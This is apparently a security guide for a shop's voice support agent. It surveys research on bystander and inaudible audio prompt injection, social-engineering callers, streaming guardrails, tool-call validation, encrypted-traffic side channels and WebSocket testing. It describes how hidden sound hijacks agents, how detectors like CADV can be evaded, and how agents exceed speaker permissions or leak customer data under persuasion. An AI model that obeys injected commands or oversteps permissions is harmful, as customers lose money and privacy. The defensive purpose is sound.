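Voice models are much better at recognizing commands than at recognizing that a command isn't meant for them. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, built 400 pairs of recordings. In each pair, the same command came once from the user, close to the microphone, and once from a bystander farther away. The model was supposed to call a tool for the user and stay silent for the bystander. None of the six models tested stayed silent for more than 14 per cent of the bystander's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96 per cent of the user's commands but ignored only 1 per cent of the bystander's.

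The words in each pair were identical, so a filter using only the transcript could not have told the recordings apart, but the sound contained useful evidence. After Zhang and colleagues trained one model on similar examples, it ignored 91.3 per cent of the bystander's commands and still chose the correct tool for every nearby command from the user. However, the paired recordings used synthetic speech, and the bystander differed from the user in voice, distance and timing at once. A guest who leans toward the phone would be harder to detect. The trained model also ignored 60 per cent of the user's own commands when only their distance changed. This followed the test's rules but would annoy a customer speaking from across the room.

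A model can also know who is speaking and still misjudge what that person is allowed to do. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) staged short conversations in which one person requested an action that another person controlled. GPT Realtime 2.1 handled 86.5 per cent of the English cases correctly at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 76 per cent. *MSI-Bench* also presented these cases, and others about confidential information, as speaker-labelled transcripts instead of audio. Two Gemini models still failed 10 to 22 per cent of them.

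*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live, Grok Voice 3.0 and Seeduplex 3.0, each as a tool-calling agent shared by simulated groups. Depending on the agent, 22 to 72 per cent of sessions included at least one tool call that exceeded the speaker's permissions or used the wrong person's identity. In one restaurant scene, a guest with no tool permissions asked about the size of the party, and Gemini looked up the reservation under another guest's name. The figures reflect ordinary confusion, since nobody in these scenes was attacking the agent.

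In this test, the agents supplied the requester's name, and the tools accepted it without checking. The shop's gateway instead takes the customer's identity from the login, so speech attributed to the wrong person can't give access to another customer's orders. That speech can still trigger actions the logged-in customer is authorized to take.

### AudioAgentSecurity and hidden sound

A stranger may try to instruct the agent without the user noticing. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only play sound near a device while its user is talking. The attacker has no access to the model's internals, its instructions or the logic of its tools, and can't control what the user says or time the sound perfectly.

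The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark contains 2,160 attack recordings for eight scenarios, from smart-home control to managing money. It covers ten attack types in three groups. Inaudible attacks use sound that people can't hear but a microphone may register. Low-intelligibility attacks distort speech until it resembles noise or background sound. Semantic-confusion attacks use audible speech that the user probably won't follow, such as a foreign language.

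Across 11 agents and all ten attack types, the average attack success rate was 49 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average, 69.10 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 26.95 per cent. GPT-4o-audio was near the middle at 49.60 per cent. The attack type mattered more than the agent. On Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the success rate ranged from 16 per cent for the weakest type to 92 per cent for the strongest.

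A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is secure. Flash-Lite completed 42 per cent of the user's instructions when there was no attack, so it may have missed many hidden commands because it often fails to follow commands of any kind. Gemini 3 Pro Preview completed 93 per cent of the user's instructions without an attack and 41 per cent during one. A customer might therefore notice an attack because the agent fails to do what they asked.

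Most of these results are records of tool calls in a sandbox. Another language model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker, and Liu and colleagues caution that the records don't prove a real product would carry out the same action. In the shop, for example, a tool call still has to pass the gateway's checks. The sandbox also fed recordings straight to the models, whereas an inaudible attack in a room depends on the microphone's hardware. Providers have since released newer voice models, but the tests described above used bystanders and confused groups on those models, not hidden sound.

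Physical tests gave some evidence that the attacks work outside the sandbox. The average success rate fell from 69 per cent when the sound came from straight ahead to 28 per cent when it came from the side. In a listening study, 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory used a Doubao AI Smartphone, which has a built-in agent, and made 600 judgements. They rarely noticed the inaudible attacks, about 60 per cent of which succeeded, but often noticed the distorted sounds. With semantic confusion, they could hear a voice but often didn't understand it. All the volunteers were aged between 20 and 40 and had passed a hearing test, so the study provides little evidence about other groups.

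In a separate demonstration on the same phone, a hidden command made the assistant share the user's live location and send the link by text message. The paper describes the setting as a noisy office in one passage and a quiet office in another. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on a commercial device, but not how often it would succeed.

Hidden commands can also arrive in recordings that the user gives the agent. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent across 13 models. The attack also affected commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. The attacker needs access to the internals of the target model or a closely related one, which is a stronger assumption than Liu and colleagues make. For the shop, an uploaded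 recording of a rattling lamp is therefore untrusted input, like a gift message.

### Interruptions while the agent is speaking

A full-duplex model listens while it speaks, so sound from the room can change its behaviour mid-answer. Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) found in *DuplexJail* that the timing of a spoken interruption can affect whether such a model keeps to its safety rules, although the direction of the effect differed among the four open models they tested. They didn't test tool calls.

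Ordinary interruptions also cause errors. When Xiong and colleagues played an unrelated remark from a bystander during an answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro continued correctly in 86.5 per cent of cases and GPT Realtime 2.1 in 83.6 per cent. In another test, GPT Realtime 2.1 responded in 28.1 per cent of cases when people in the room were still talking among themselves and nobody had addressed it. Lin and colleagues found that turning overlapping speech into separate turns raised the task success of the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 from 19.4 to 26.8 per cent, which suggests that overlap accounted for only a small part of its failures.

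The gateway should let an interruption stop the agent's speech but should not treat the interruption as a decision, even if the interrupting voice says "yes". It should also wait for the customer to finish their turn before acting on an amount. Latif and colleagues give the example of someone who says "Fifty, sorry, fifteen" to an agent that has already acted on the first number.

Repeated noise can stop an agent from finishing a sentence. After several interruptions in a row, the shop can move the request to the web page or the telephone keypad. A push-to-talk button also helps in the browser because it closes the microphone while the agent speaks. It doesn't offer protection while the customer is talking, which is when Liu and colleagues' attacker acts.

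### Separating the voices with CADV

Liu and colleagues propose a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice. CADV first splits the mixed audio into a dominant voice, which it assumes is the user's, and a quieter track. It then measures how similar the two voices are, and finally transcribes the quieter track to check for meaningful words. It blocks the input only if the quieter track is loud enough to count, its voice differs from the dominant one, and its words could be an instruction.

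Detection reached up to 96 per cent, depending on the attack type. The table averages the researchers' results within each group of attacks.

| Attack group | Number of types | Average success without CADV | Average success with CADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | 2 | 76.1% | 18.1% |
| Low intelligibility | 5 | 34.2% | 7.0% |
| Semantic confusion | 3 | 57.0% | 22.7% |
| All types | 10 | 49.4% | 13.9% |

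In a comparison on one model, two defences that only changed the prompt reduced the attacks less than CADV did. They take effect after the model has received the mixed audio, while CADV can stop the audio before it reaches the model. The shop could run such a check on its gateway because the gateway relays the audio. If the browser sent audio directly to the provider, the model would receive a command before the gateway could block it.

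False alarms depend on where the user is. With noise from a station, street, bus or park, CADV wrongly blocked at most 1.5 per cent of harmless instructions. The figure rose to 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a meeting room where several people were talking. These errors add up over a conversation. If a customer speaks ten times and each false alarm is independent, the chance of at least one is:

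1 per cent per turn: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

14 per cent per turn: 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78 per cent

An alert should lead to a further check before a sensitive action, not end the call, because a support agent that blocked most customers calling from cafeterias would be useless.

CADV may mistake an attacker's sound for the user if it is louder than the user's voice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less reliable when an attacker replays the user's own voice or uses a good clone of it. CADV also has nothing to compare when only one person is speaking, even if that person is an impostor.

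### VoiceSHIELD and noise training

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from the company Emvo that classifies speech without waiting for a transcript. The filter uses part of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to turn the sound into numerical features, then averages them over the whole clip. A small classifier uses the averages to estimate the probability that the speech is malicious. This takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, and Whisper can produce a transcript in parallel.

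On 947 test clips, the filter was right 99.16 per cent of the time. It missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. Even these rates would produce many false alarms in the shop, because malicious speech is rare. Suppose that customers speak 10,000 times a day and ten of those turns are malicious:

Correct alerts: 10 × 293/300 ≈ 10

False alerts: 9,990 × 1/647 ≈ 15

The results would probably be worse in real use. Voice actors recorded all the clips in English in studios, and Ranjan and colleagues didn't test telephone audio. Four of the seven missed clips had significant background noise. Averaging over the clip may also hide a short command inside a long turn. The paper gives the miss rate for its default setting as 2.33 per cent in one table and 2.00 per cent in another, so the decimals may not be reliable, though the difference matters little in practice.

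VoiceSHIELD looks for malicious speech, such as an attempt to extract a password. A guest's polite request for a refund contains nothing malicious, so the filter would not be expected to flag it.

Model providers can also train a voice model to resist hidden sound. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) added carefully shaped noise during training and taught the model to respond the same way with and without it. The share of attacks that forced a chosen response fell from 91.7 to 8.3 per cent, even though the attacker fully knew the model and the defence. Speech quality dropped by about 2 per cent, and the model runs at its normal speed. A separate, slower version has a mathematical guarantee, but only against changes to the sound far weaker than those in the attack tests.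 The shop can't retrain a hosted model, so it has to ask its provider about this kind of protection.

### When the agent should ask

An agent that can't tell who is speaking can ask before it acts. Latif and colleagues add a separate step between the model and its tools that decides whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent, based on evidence such as the speaker's identity, the clarity of the words and the risk of the action. On recorded audio, this cut the share of side talk that the agent acted on from 41 per cent to between 7 and 10 per cent. The agent still served 83 to 85 per cent of valid requests, provided its questions got useful answers.

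They also derive a rule for when to ask. Let *p* be the probability that an authorized person wanted the action, *G* the benefit of a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *κ* the cost of asking. Acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and asking is worth *G* − *κ* if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore act without asking only if:

*p* ≥ 1 − *κ*/(*G* + *C*)

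Suppose that a correct action is worth $5 to the shop and a question costs 50 cents of the customer's patience. A mistaken parcel lookup costs $1 and a mistaken refund costs $50:

Parcel lookup: 1 − 0.50/(5 + 1) ≈ 92 per cent

Refund: 1 − 0.50/(5 + 50) ≈ 99 per cent

For a $500 refund, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. The results on bystanders give no reason to trust a voice model's confidence at that level, so the agent should always ask before acting. The rule also assumes that the answer is reliable, but a bystander could answer a spoken question. The agent should therefore confirm costly actions through a screen, a keypad or another person.

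### Cloned voices and speaker verification

Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored sample and accepts it if the two are similar enough. It could help reject speech from a guest or a television, if software can separate that speech from the customer's. It is weaker against a cloned voice, because the clone is made to sound like the stored sample. Cloning is now routine enough that Xiong and colleagues cloned 96 voices from public recordings to create the speakers for their test scenes.

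*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in audio agents, lists defences that make a person's recordings harder to clone, mark synthetic speech so that software can recognize it, or check that a live person is speaking. According to the survey, these measures make a system less likely to accept an imitation. The survey also warns that filtering out background speech doesn't authenticate the speaker who remains.

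Verification also needs a stored voice sample for each customer, which the shop would have to collect from people who may call only once. A customer whose voice is stolen cannot replace it as they would a password. If the system wrongly accepts one stranger in 100, an attacker who tries 100 accounts can also expect to get into one of them without cloning a voice.

*Voice Agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence about who spoke from permission to act. A voice match can be correct even when the customer hasn't authorized anything, because the agent may be hearing a recording of the customer or mistaking a remark to a friend for an order. The shop can request the keypad code again when the voice doesn't match, but it shouldn't let a match replace the code.

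### Callers who persuade the agent

A legitimate caller passes every identity check. *Aegis* (2026), a study that tests a simulated bank's voice agent, gives the attacker valid credentials in every scenario except the one about bypassing authentication. The attacker then tries to get more from the agent through urgency, false authority and patient conversation.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) defines social engineering attacks as those in which the attacker can only send messages from outside and can't change the agent's instructions or plant text in tool results. Any harmful tool call is then the agent's own decision under pressure from those messages. A filter for injected commands may miss these attacks because the conversation can consist entirely of plausible claims.

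In an example from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a text agent based on GPT-5.2 disclosed a customer's email address, phone number and postal address to someone who claimed to be an internal billing specialist. The case doesn't show how often a voice agent would do the same, but the mistake of accepting a claim as proof of authority doesn't depend on whether the claim is typed or spoken. The shop's restricted order lookups would not give such a caller any information.

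### Limiting what speech can authorize

Speaker verification and filters reduce the number of bad requests that reach a tool, and limits on what speech can authorize reduce the damage from those that get through.

| Control | Bystander or loudspeaker | Hidden sound | Cloned voice | Persuasive caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | Helps if software can isolate the voice | May help if software can isolate the sound | Weak against a good clone | No effect |
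| Transcript filter | Misses ordinary requests | Misses words that the transcript omits | Misses ordinary requests | May catch crude attempts |
| Limits on speech | Cap the damage | Cap the damage | Cap the damage | Cap the damage |

The shop can set these limits by action:

| Action | What speech can do | What else the gateway requires |
|---|---|---|
| Track a parcel | Start it | Login or keypad code |
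| Learn a delivery address | Request it | Display on the logged-in page; the agent never reads it aloud |
| Refund of $50 or less | Request and confirm it | Login or keypad code; refund totals; original card |
| Refund above $50 | Request it | Supervisor's decision in the console |
| Change a phone number or email address | Nothing | Customer makes the change on the logged-in page |

The last rule protects the keypad code, which the shop sends to the contact details on file. If callers could change those details by voice, a successful impostor could have every later code sent to their own phone.

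Suppose that a popular video contains a hidden command to request a refund, and that it plays near 200 customers while they are talking to the agent on the same day. Each has an order worth at least $500. In one version of the shop, speech can authorize refunds of up to $500, and a detector lets through 14 per cent of the commands, about the average success rate with CADV:

200 × 0.14 × $500 = $14,000

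In the other version, speech can authorize at most $50 per order, and detection fails completely:

200 × $50 = $10,000 in requests

The $2,000 daily limit on automatic refunds stops most of these, so the shop without a working detector loses far less. Larger requests still wait for a supervisor, and refunds go only to the customers' own cards, so the maker of the video earns nothing.

Detection is still useful with these limits in place. An attacker could use up the daily allowance, and honest customers would then have to wait for a supervisor. Some customers can't easily use a screen or keypad, so the shop needs staff who can verify them another way. A detector with few false alarms would reduce both problems, but the shop should choose its limits as if it had no detector.

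## Limiting what escapes while output is still streaming

The agent's speech can also cause harm, for example by promising a refund that nobody has approved or reading out an address that the shop shows only to logged-in customers. A streaming guardrail, which checks output while the model is still producing it, can catch such a sentence. But a voice agent starts speaking before its answer is complete, so the customer may hear the sentence before the check finishes.

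### How far the text runs ahead of the sound

The guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK check the transcript of the agent's speech. OpenAI runs them after every 100 characters by default and again when the transcript is complete. Version 0.11.6 of the package still has this default. At 2.5 words a second and six characters a word, counting the space, one interval covers about seven seconds of speech:

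100 ÷ (2.5 × 6) ≈ 6.7 seconds

OpenAI says that generating the transcript usually takes less time than speaking it, so the guardrail can often stop unsafe speech before the user hears it. Suppose that the text arrives four times as fast as the agent speaks, that playback starts at once, and that each check takes half a second:

First result: 6.7 ÷ 4 + 0.5 ≈ 2.2 seconds after playback starts

Second result: 13.3 ÷ 4 + 0.5 ≈ 3.8 seconds after playback starts

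The customer hears about five words before the first result. The second 100 characters start playing at 6.7 seconds, so the gateway has time to stop them. Under these assumptions, only the opening of each answer plays before its result arrives, as long as the text arrives at least 2.2 times as fast as the speech. If the text arrives only as fast as the speech, the customer hears every passage in full before its result arrives.

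The shop should therefore measure this lead on its own system. A shorter interval between checks reduces the exposure. With a check every 25 characters, the first result would arrive after 0.9 seconds. However, the gateway would run four times as many checks, and the first result would be based on only four words.

If the web page displays captions as soon as they arrive, the customer can read an unsafe sentence before the agent speaks it. The gateway should release captions together with the matching audio.

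### Three release policies

The gateway can hold the whole answer until it passes a check, hold and check one short passage at a time, or play everything immediately and stop if a check fails. The table compares these policies for a 20-second answer, using the same half-second check for each.

| Policy | Added delay, text four times as fast as speech | Added delay, text in step with speech | What can slip out |
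|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 5.5 s | 20.5 s | Whatever the check misses |
| Hold 100 characters at a time | 2.2 s | 7.2 s | Also statements that only later text shows to be harmful |
| Stop after the fact | None | None | Also the first 2.2 s of the answer, or whole passages if the text has no lead |

A short buffer suits the shop's support agent. The gateway can fill the 2.2-second pause with a recorded phrase, such as "Let me look at that for you." Without the relay, the gateway could stop the audio only after it had started playing.

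When a check fails, the gateway has to make the browser discard its queued audio, as it does after a barge-in. The SDK sends the model a message explaining why the guardrail stopped it, so the model can correct itself. The corrected answer needs checking too.

The gateway can withhold from the model any data that the agent should never say, instead of relying on a guardrail to catch it. For example, if the parcel lookup leaves out the delivery address, the model can't read it aloud.

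### Measured performance

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor trained to judge unfinished text. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it, and stops the response after a set number of harmful tokens. Raising that number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

The monitor achieved a macro F1 score above 0.95, comparable to checks that read the complete response. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, averaged over harmful and harmless responses. The monitor needed only the first 18 per cent of the tokens on average. That is early for a written answer but may be late for a spoken one. In the largest group of harmful responses in the dataset, the average length was about 416 words:

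416 × 0.18 ≈ 75 words

75 ÷ 2.5 = 30 seconds of speech

The percentage may not hold for shorter answers. Nearly half the sentences in those responses were harmful, which made the harm easier to find than a single false promise would be. The shop would have to test a guardrail on its own refund conversations.

*SentGuard* (2026) argues that checking individual tokens leads to unstable decisions and false alarms because each token carries only a fragment of the meaning. Its guardrail checks at the end of each sentence while the model continues writing. This would help with a sentence such as "You'll get a full refund if a supervisor approves it", which looks like an unauthorized promise until the condition arrives. The shop could also end its buffer at a full stop. But a later sentence can still change the meaning, and *FreoStream* (2026) notes that streaming guardrails lack the text still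 to come.

*Kelp* (2025) uses the model's internal signals to detect risk during generation. The shop can't use this method with a hosted voice model because the provider doesn't expose those signals.

### Why tool calls must wait

A tool call has to wait until its arguments are complete, even if the agent is already speaking. The agent can correct a wrong sentence in the next one, but a shop may be unable to recover a wrong payment.

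An interface may report a tool call before any of its arguments arrive. In an example from Qwen Cloud's *Server events*, a call to a weather tool has a name and an ID, but its status is "in_progress" and its arguments are empty. A strict JSON parser rejects incomplete arguments, but some programs repair unfinished JSON so that a screen can show progress. If the amount of an $80 refund is cut off partway, the repaired JSON could be a valid request for 80 cents.

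Fields that haven't arrived yet are just as dangerous. A request to cancel an order except for the lamp looks like a request to cancel the whole order until the exception arrives. Schema validation won't catch this if the exception is an optional field.

The gateway should collect the fragments under the call's ID and not act on them until the provider marks the call as complete. It should then parse the arguments strictly, validate them and run its other checks, including any approval. If an interruption or a guardrail stops the response first, the gateway should discard the fragments. OpenAI's *Realtime* lists "completed", "incomplete" and "in_progress" as possible statuses for conversation items but says that the status has no effect on the conversation, so the gateway has to block incomplete calls itself.

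Waiting costs little. If the arguments of a refund take 40 characters and arrive at the speed assumed above, they are complete in less than a second:

40 ÷ (4 × 15) ≈ 0.7 seconds

The SDK's output guardrails don't replace this validation, because they check what the agent says, not the arguments it sends to tools. They also run asynchronously, so a tool could run before a guardrail rejects the speech in the same response. The gateway should wait for both the validation and guardrail results before allowing a refund.

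### The record after an interruption

The same lead that gives a guardrail time to act can make the record misleading. Suppose that the agent says:

"We can refund eighty dollars to your card. This closes your claim, so we can't send a replacement."

These 18 words take 7.2 seconds to speak, but a model generating text four times as fast finishes them in 1.8 seconds. If the customer says "yes, great" after four seconds, they have heard about ten words, ending with "This closes". In a log of the generated text, they would appear to have agreed to give up the replacement, although they never heard that condition.

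The conversation history has the opposite problem. After a barge-in, the SDK cuts the agent's audio to the part the user heard, and the interrupted response keeps no final transcript. An investigator who has only this history may be unable to tell what the agent was saying when the customer agreed. The application can also edit the history, and the SDK doesn't store audio in it by default. The shop needs a separate record that the application can add to but not change:

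- the text the model generated
- the audio the gateway sent, with times
- the playback position the browser reported
- the time of the interruption and the customer's reply
- any guardrail result and the action that followed

The browser's report of how much audio it played could be inaccurate or deliberately false. If the gateway sends audio no more than one second ahead of playback, its record of what it sent limits the uncertainty about what the customer heard, because the customer can't have heard audio that the gateway never sent. Limiting how far ahead the gateway sends also leaves less audio to discard when a guardrail stops the agent.

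If a customer interrupts the agent while it is stating a condition, the gateway should have the agent repeat the condition and ask again. If a guardrail stops the agent, staff need a record of what the customer heard, so they can check whether it included part of an address or a promise that the shop must correct.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

TLS hides the words in a stream, but a network observer can still see the size and timing of the packets. With common ciphers, the encrypted data is longer than the original by a constant amount, so the observer can work out how much text arrives and when.

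In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used these sizes to work out the length of each token in an assistant's reply, then used a language model to turn the sequence of lengths into likely sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of responses and inferred the topic of 55 per cent.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried only to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, then tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

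They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a classifier that finds every target without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score, 71.2 per cent, was for Amazon's Nova Lite.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile. Four models drop to 10.5 per cent precision when the observer tries to find half the targets, which is what a single false alarm would produce in a test with 2,343 harmless conversations, a fifth of the total:

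0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 10.5 per cent

The "100 per cent" therefore probably means no false alarms in a few thousand conversations, which is too few to establish the false-alarm rate in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also expect that more training data and longer conversations could make the attack stronger.

### Padding, batching and their costs

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was less responsive to them than most models:

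| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in each event |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in groups |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

The researchers measured padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two countermeasures. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" containing random text of varying length. Microsoft copied it for its Azure service, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". xAI also deployed a fix, but some other providers declined or didn't respond. The scores for the 28 models predate all these fixes.

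Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, although the attack score fell by less than five points. The study's projections give some support to Microsoft's view. A model with a score of 93.4 per cent had a projected precision of 2.3 per cent when the observer tried to find a tenth of the targets. A better classifier could raise that precision.

Batching tokens is an unreliable defence on its own. Alibaba's models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and attacks on them still scored around 99 per cent. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that an observer can estimate token lengths even within grouped packets.

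A later benchmark shows that traffic can reveal more than the topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of ten models had produced a response. They identified the kind of prompt it answered, from six, with 76.7 per cent accuracy, and the task a group of agents was working on, from ten, with up to 90.7 per cent. They hosted the models themselves and the classifier chose from a fixed list, so the results don't show how well vendors' padding works or how the attack would perform on unfamiliar traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that such analysis gives only a probable answer, and that it requires a place to capture the traffic and classifiers trained for each agent and provider.

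### Voice sessions over WebSockets

Researchers don't appear to have published a test of these attacks on language-model voice sessions over WebSockets. The closest evidence comes from older voice assistants. *PriVA-C* (Ahmed, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) recorded encrypted traffic from 100 Alexa commands, each repeated 100 times. An existing attack identified the command in 88 per cent of cases. With 50 commands each, the attack did about as well on Google Assistant and reached 86 per cent on Siri. On Alexa, it identified 78 to 79 per cent using traffic in either direction alone.

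These figures may overstate the risk to a voice agent. Ahmed and colleagues replayed the same audio file each time they repeated an Alexa command, but callers phrase the same request in different ways. Some commands also made the device contact a recognizable outside service, such as a news site. In the shop, the gateway makes those connections, so they don't appear in the customer's traffic.

The audio format gives the shop some protection. Uncompressed speech takes 64,000 bytes a second in base64 whatever the words are, so the size of an audio event doesn't reveal the length of a word. An observer can still work out how long each answer lasts from its total size. A fixed sentence that lasts 3.2 seconds always takes up about 205 kilobytes, so an observer might learn to recognize it.

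Transcript events sent alongside the audio could reveal word lengths, as streamed text does in a chat. Qwen Cloud's event for the user's transcript has an "obfuscation" field. *Class ResponseAudioTranscriptDeltaEvent*, the documentation of OpenAI's event for the agent's transcript, lists no padding field among its methods, though OpenAI may still pad the event. The gateway can solve the problem on the customer's connection by sending captions one sentence at a time with random padding, since it already holds that much text for the guardrail.

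Hiding the length of answers requires a constant flow of data. Ahmed and colleagues' own defence keeps traffic at fixed rates that vary by phase of the interaction, and it cut the accuracy of the attack on Alexa from 89 to 13 per cent. An older constant-rate method, BuFLO, cut it to 10 per cent but sent about 11 times as much data. The overhead would be much lower for the shop because its audio already has a constant rate. The gateway would send silence whenever the agent isn't speaking, for a total of 230 megabytes an hour, or about 2 cents at the bandwidth price assumed earlier. The browser would also have to send at a constant rate, with silence replacing the microphone's sound when the customer mutes it.

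The shop may decide that hiding the topic of a call about a lamp isn't worth the work. A clinic or law firm has a stronger reason to hide what its calls are about, but should first test the design on its own traffic. Even a constant flow reveals when a call starts and ends.

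## Testing the whole surface

Written rules protect the shop only if the running software enforces them. OpenClaw and AutoGen Studio each had a check on one route that was missing from another. A tester can find such gaps by sending input that the system should refuse. The tests can start with connections and finish with load, since load tests are the most likely to bring the system down.

### Preparing the test system

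The tester needs a complete copy of the shop's system, with invented customers and a payment service in test mode. The shop may attack this copy freely, but it needs permission before attacking the delivery firm's server. It should also check which tests its model provider allows.

In most tests, a script can replace the voice model. The script sends the exact tool calls the tester chooses, at the chosen moment, so failures are easy to reproduce and the tests incur no model charges. Only tests of the model's judgement need the real model.

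Each refusal test also needs a matching request that should succeed. If the tester's login has expired, the gateway refuses everything and a broken permission check appears to work. The tester should look for effects in the database and payment records, because the agent's reply can be misleading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool call.

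### Inventory of ports and endpoints

The tester starts every program with its default settings, including the helper on the supervisor's computer, and lists the open ports on each machine. The list should match the shop's documentation, and other machines should be unable to connect to the helper's port. The test fails if nobody can explain an open port or if a local service accepts connections from other machines.

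One port can serve many endpoints, so the tester also needs the routes from the source code. OWASP's *Testing WebSockets (OTG CLIENT 005)*, an archived page of its testing guide, suggests finding the endpoints a browser uses by searching the client-side code for `ws://` and `wss://` addresses and watching connections in the browser's developer tools.

The inventory should include outgoing connections too. OpenClaw's control page sent its token to whatever gateway address a link supplied, and testing the gateway's handshake would not have revealed this. The tester can set up a second server, give the console its address, and check what arrives. The console should refuse to connect, and it fails the test if the second server receives a token.

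### Handshake tests

The tester first records a handshake that the gateway accepts, then changes one detail at a time. If a request has two faults, the gateway may refuse it for one, and the tester can't tell whether it checks for the other.

| Change to a valid handshake | Correct response | Known flaw the test would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of an unrelated site | Refusal | OpenClaw's gateway, Cline Kanban |
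| Origin that merely contains the permitted domain name | Refusal | ASUS driver software |
| Same foreign domain in Host and Origin | Refusal | MCP Inspector, Playwright MCP |
| No credential | Refusal | Claude Code's extensions, AutoGen Studio |
| Made-up token | Refusal | OpenClaw before 2026.2.2 |
| Repeated wrong passwords from localhost | Refusal of further attempts after the limit | ClawJacked |

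The test for partial matches is useful beyond the ASUS case. MITRE lists a gaming client that also compared only part of the origin.

A correct refusal has any status except 101 and comes before the gateway sends an event. A server that accepts the connection and closes it a moment later fails the test, because it may already have sent data. Cline Kanban, for instance, sent a full snapshot as soon as a client connected.

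OWASP's archived page suggests connecting with a separate WebSocket client and treats success as a sign that the server may not check the origin. Success doesn't prove this, because such a client can omit the Origin header, and a server might accept a missing header from programs while still refusing foreign websites. The tester should therefore set a foreign origin explicitly. The tests must cover every endpoint and every type of client the server recognizes, since ClawJacked exploited an origin check that applied only to some clients.

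Refused handshakes can still reach the logs, so the tester can put a harmless, unusual phrase in a header and search the logs for it. The phrase should appear only in the field for human investigators. If it also appears in text that an agent reads, the shop has the flaw that Eye Security found in OpenClaw.

### Event-permission tests

The shop's permission table has ten event types and five parties, which makes 50 combinations. Eleven are allowed under certain conditions and 39 are forbidden. A script can log in as each party and send all 50, then repeat the 11 allowed ones with someone else's session, order or case number.

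The gateway should discard every forbidden event and leave the session, the database and the model's input unchanged. If a customer's browser sends a settings change, the gateway should also close the connection and alert staff.

Testers can't conclude anything from an absence of error messages on WebSocket. PortSwigger's *WebSocket Turbo Intruder*, which describes an extension for the company's web-testing program Burp Suite, notes that one outgoing message can produce several incoming ones. Some events produce none, so testers should compare the stored state before and after each event.

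A second round covers the other four checks with oversized messages, extra fields, tool results for calls that nobody made, and valid events sent twice. To forge a tool result, the script sends "lost in transit" from the customer's connection while a parcel lookup is open. If those words reach the model's input, the gateway has failed, even if the agent refuses the refund.

The console also needs testing, with a test server that sends it an event of a type not on its list. The event contains a script that would only change the page's title. The console should ignore the event. Open WebUI would have failed this test before version 0.6.35.

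### Approval rules as properties

Tests written by hand cover the sequences that someone thought of. In property-based testing, the tester writes down rules that must always hold, and a program generates random sequences of events to look for one that breaks them. For refunds that need a supervisor, the central rule is:

```
If request n pays at time t, then
  a supervisor approved n earlier, after the console showed it
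  the tool, arguments and session match those shown
  t is before n's expiry time
  n has not paid before
```

The other properties are:

- A request that reaches "refused", "run" or "expired" never changes state again.
- Automatic refunds on one order never total more than $50.
- No refund runs after its approver has lost the right to approve it.
- An approved request does run if its conditions still hold at payment time.

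The last one catches a gateway that satisfies all the others by never paying anyone.

The generator produces proposals, changed amounts, screen reports, approvals, withdrawals, lost connections, crashes and jumps of a simulated clock. Suppose that there are 12 kinds of event, all equally likely. A payment needs a proposal, a screen report, an approval and a payment step, in that order:

Chance that four random events form this sequence: 1 ÷ 12⁴ = 1 in 20,736

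Most random event sequences would never reach a payment, so the generator should usually choose an event that is valid in the current state and only sometimes an invalid one.

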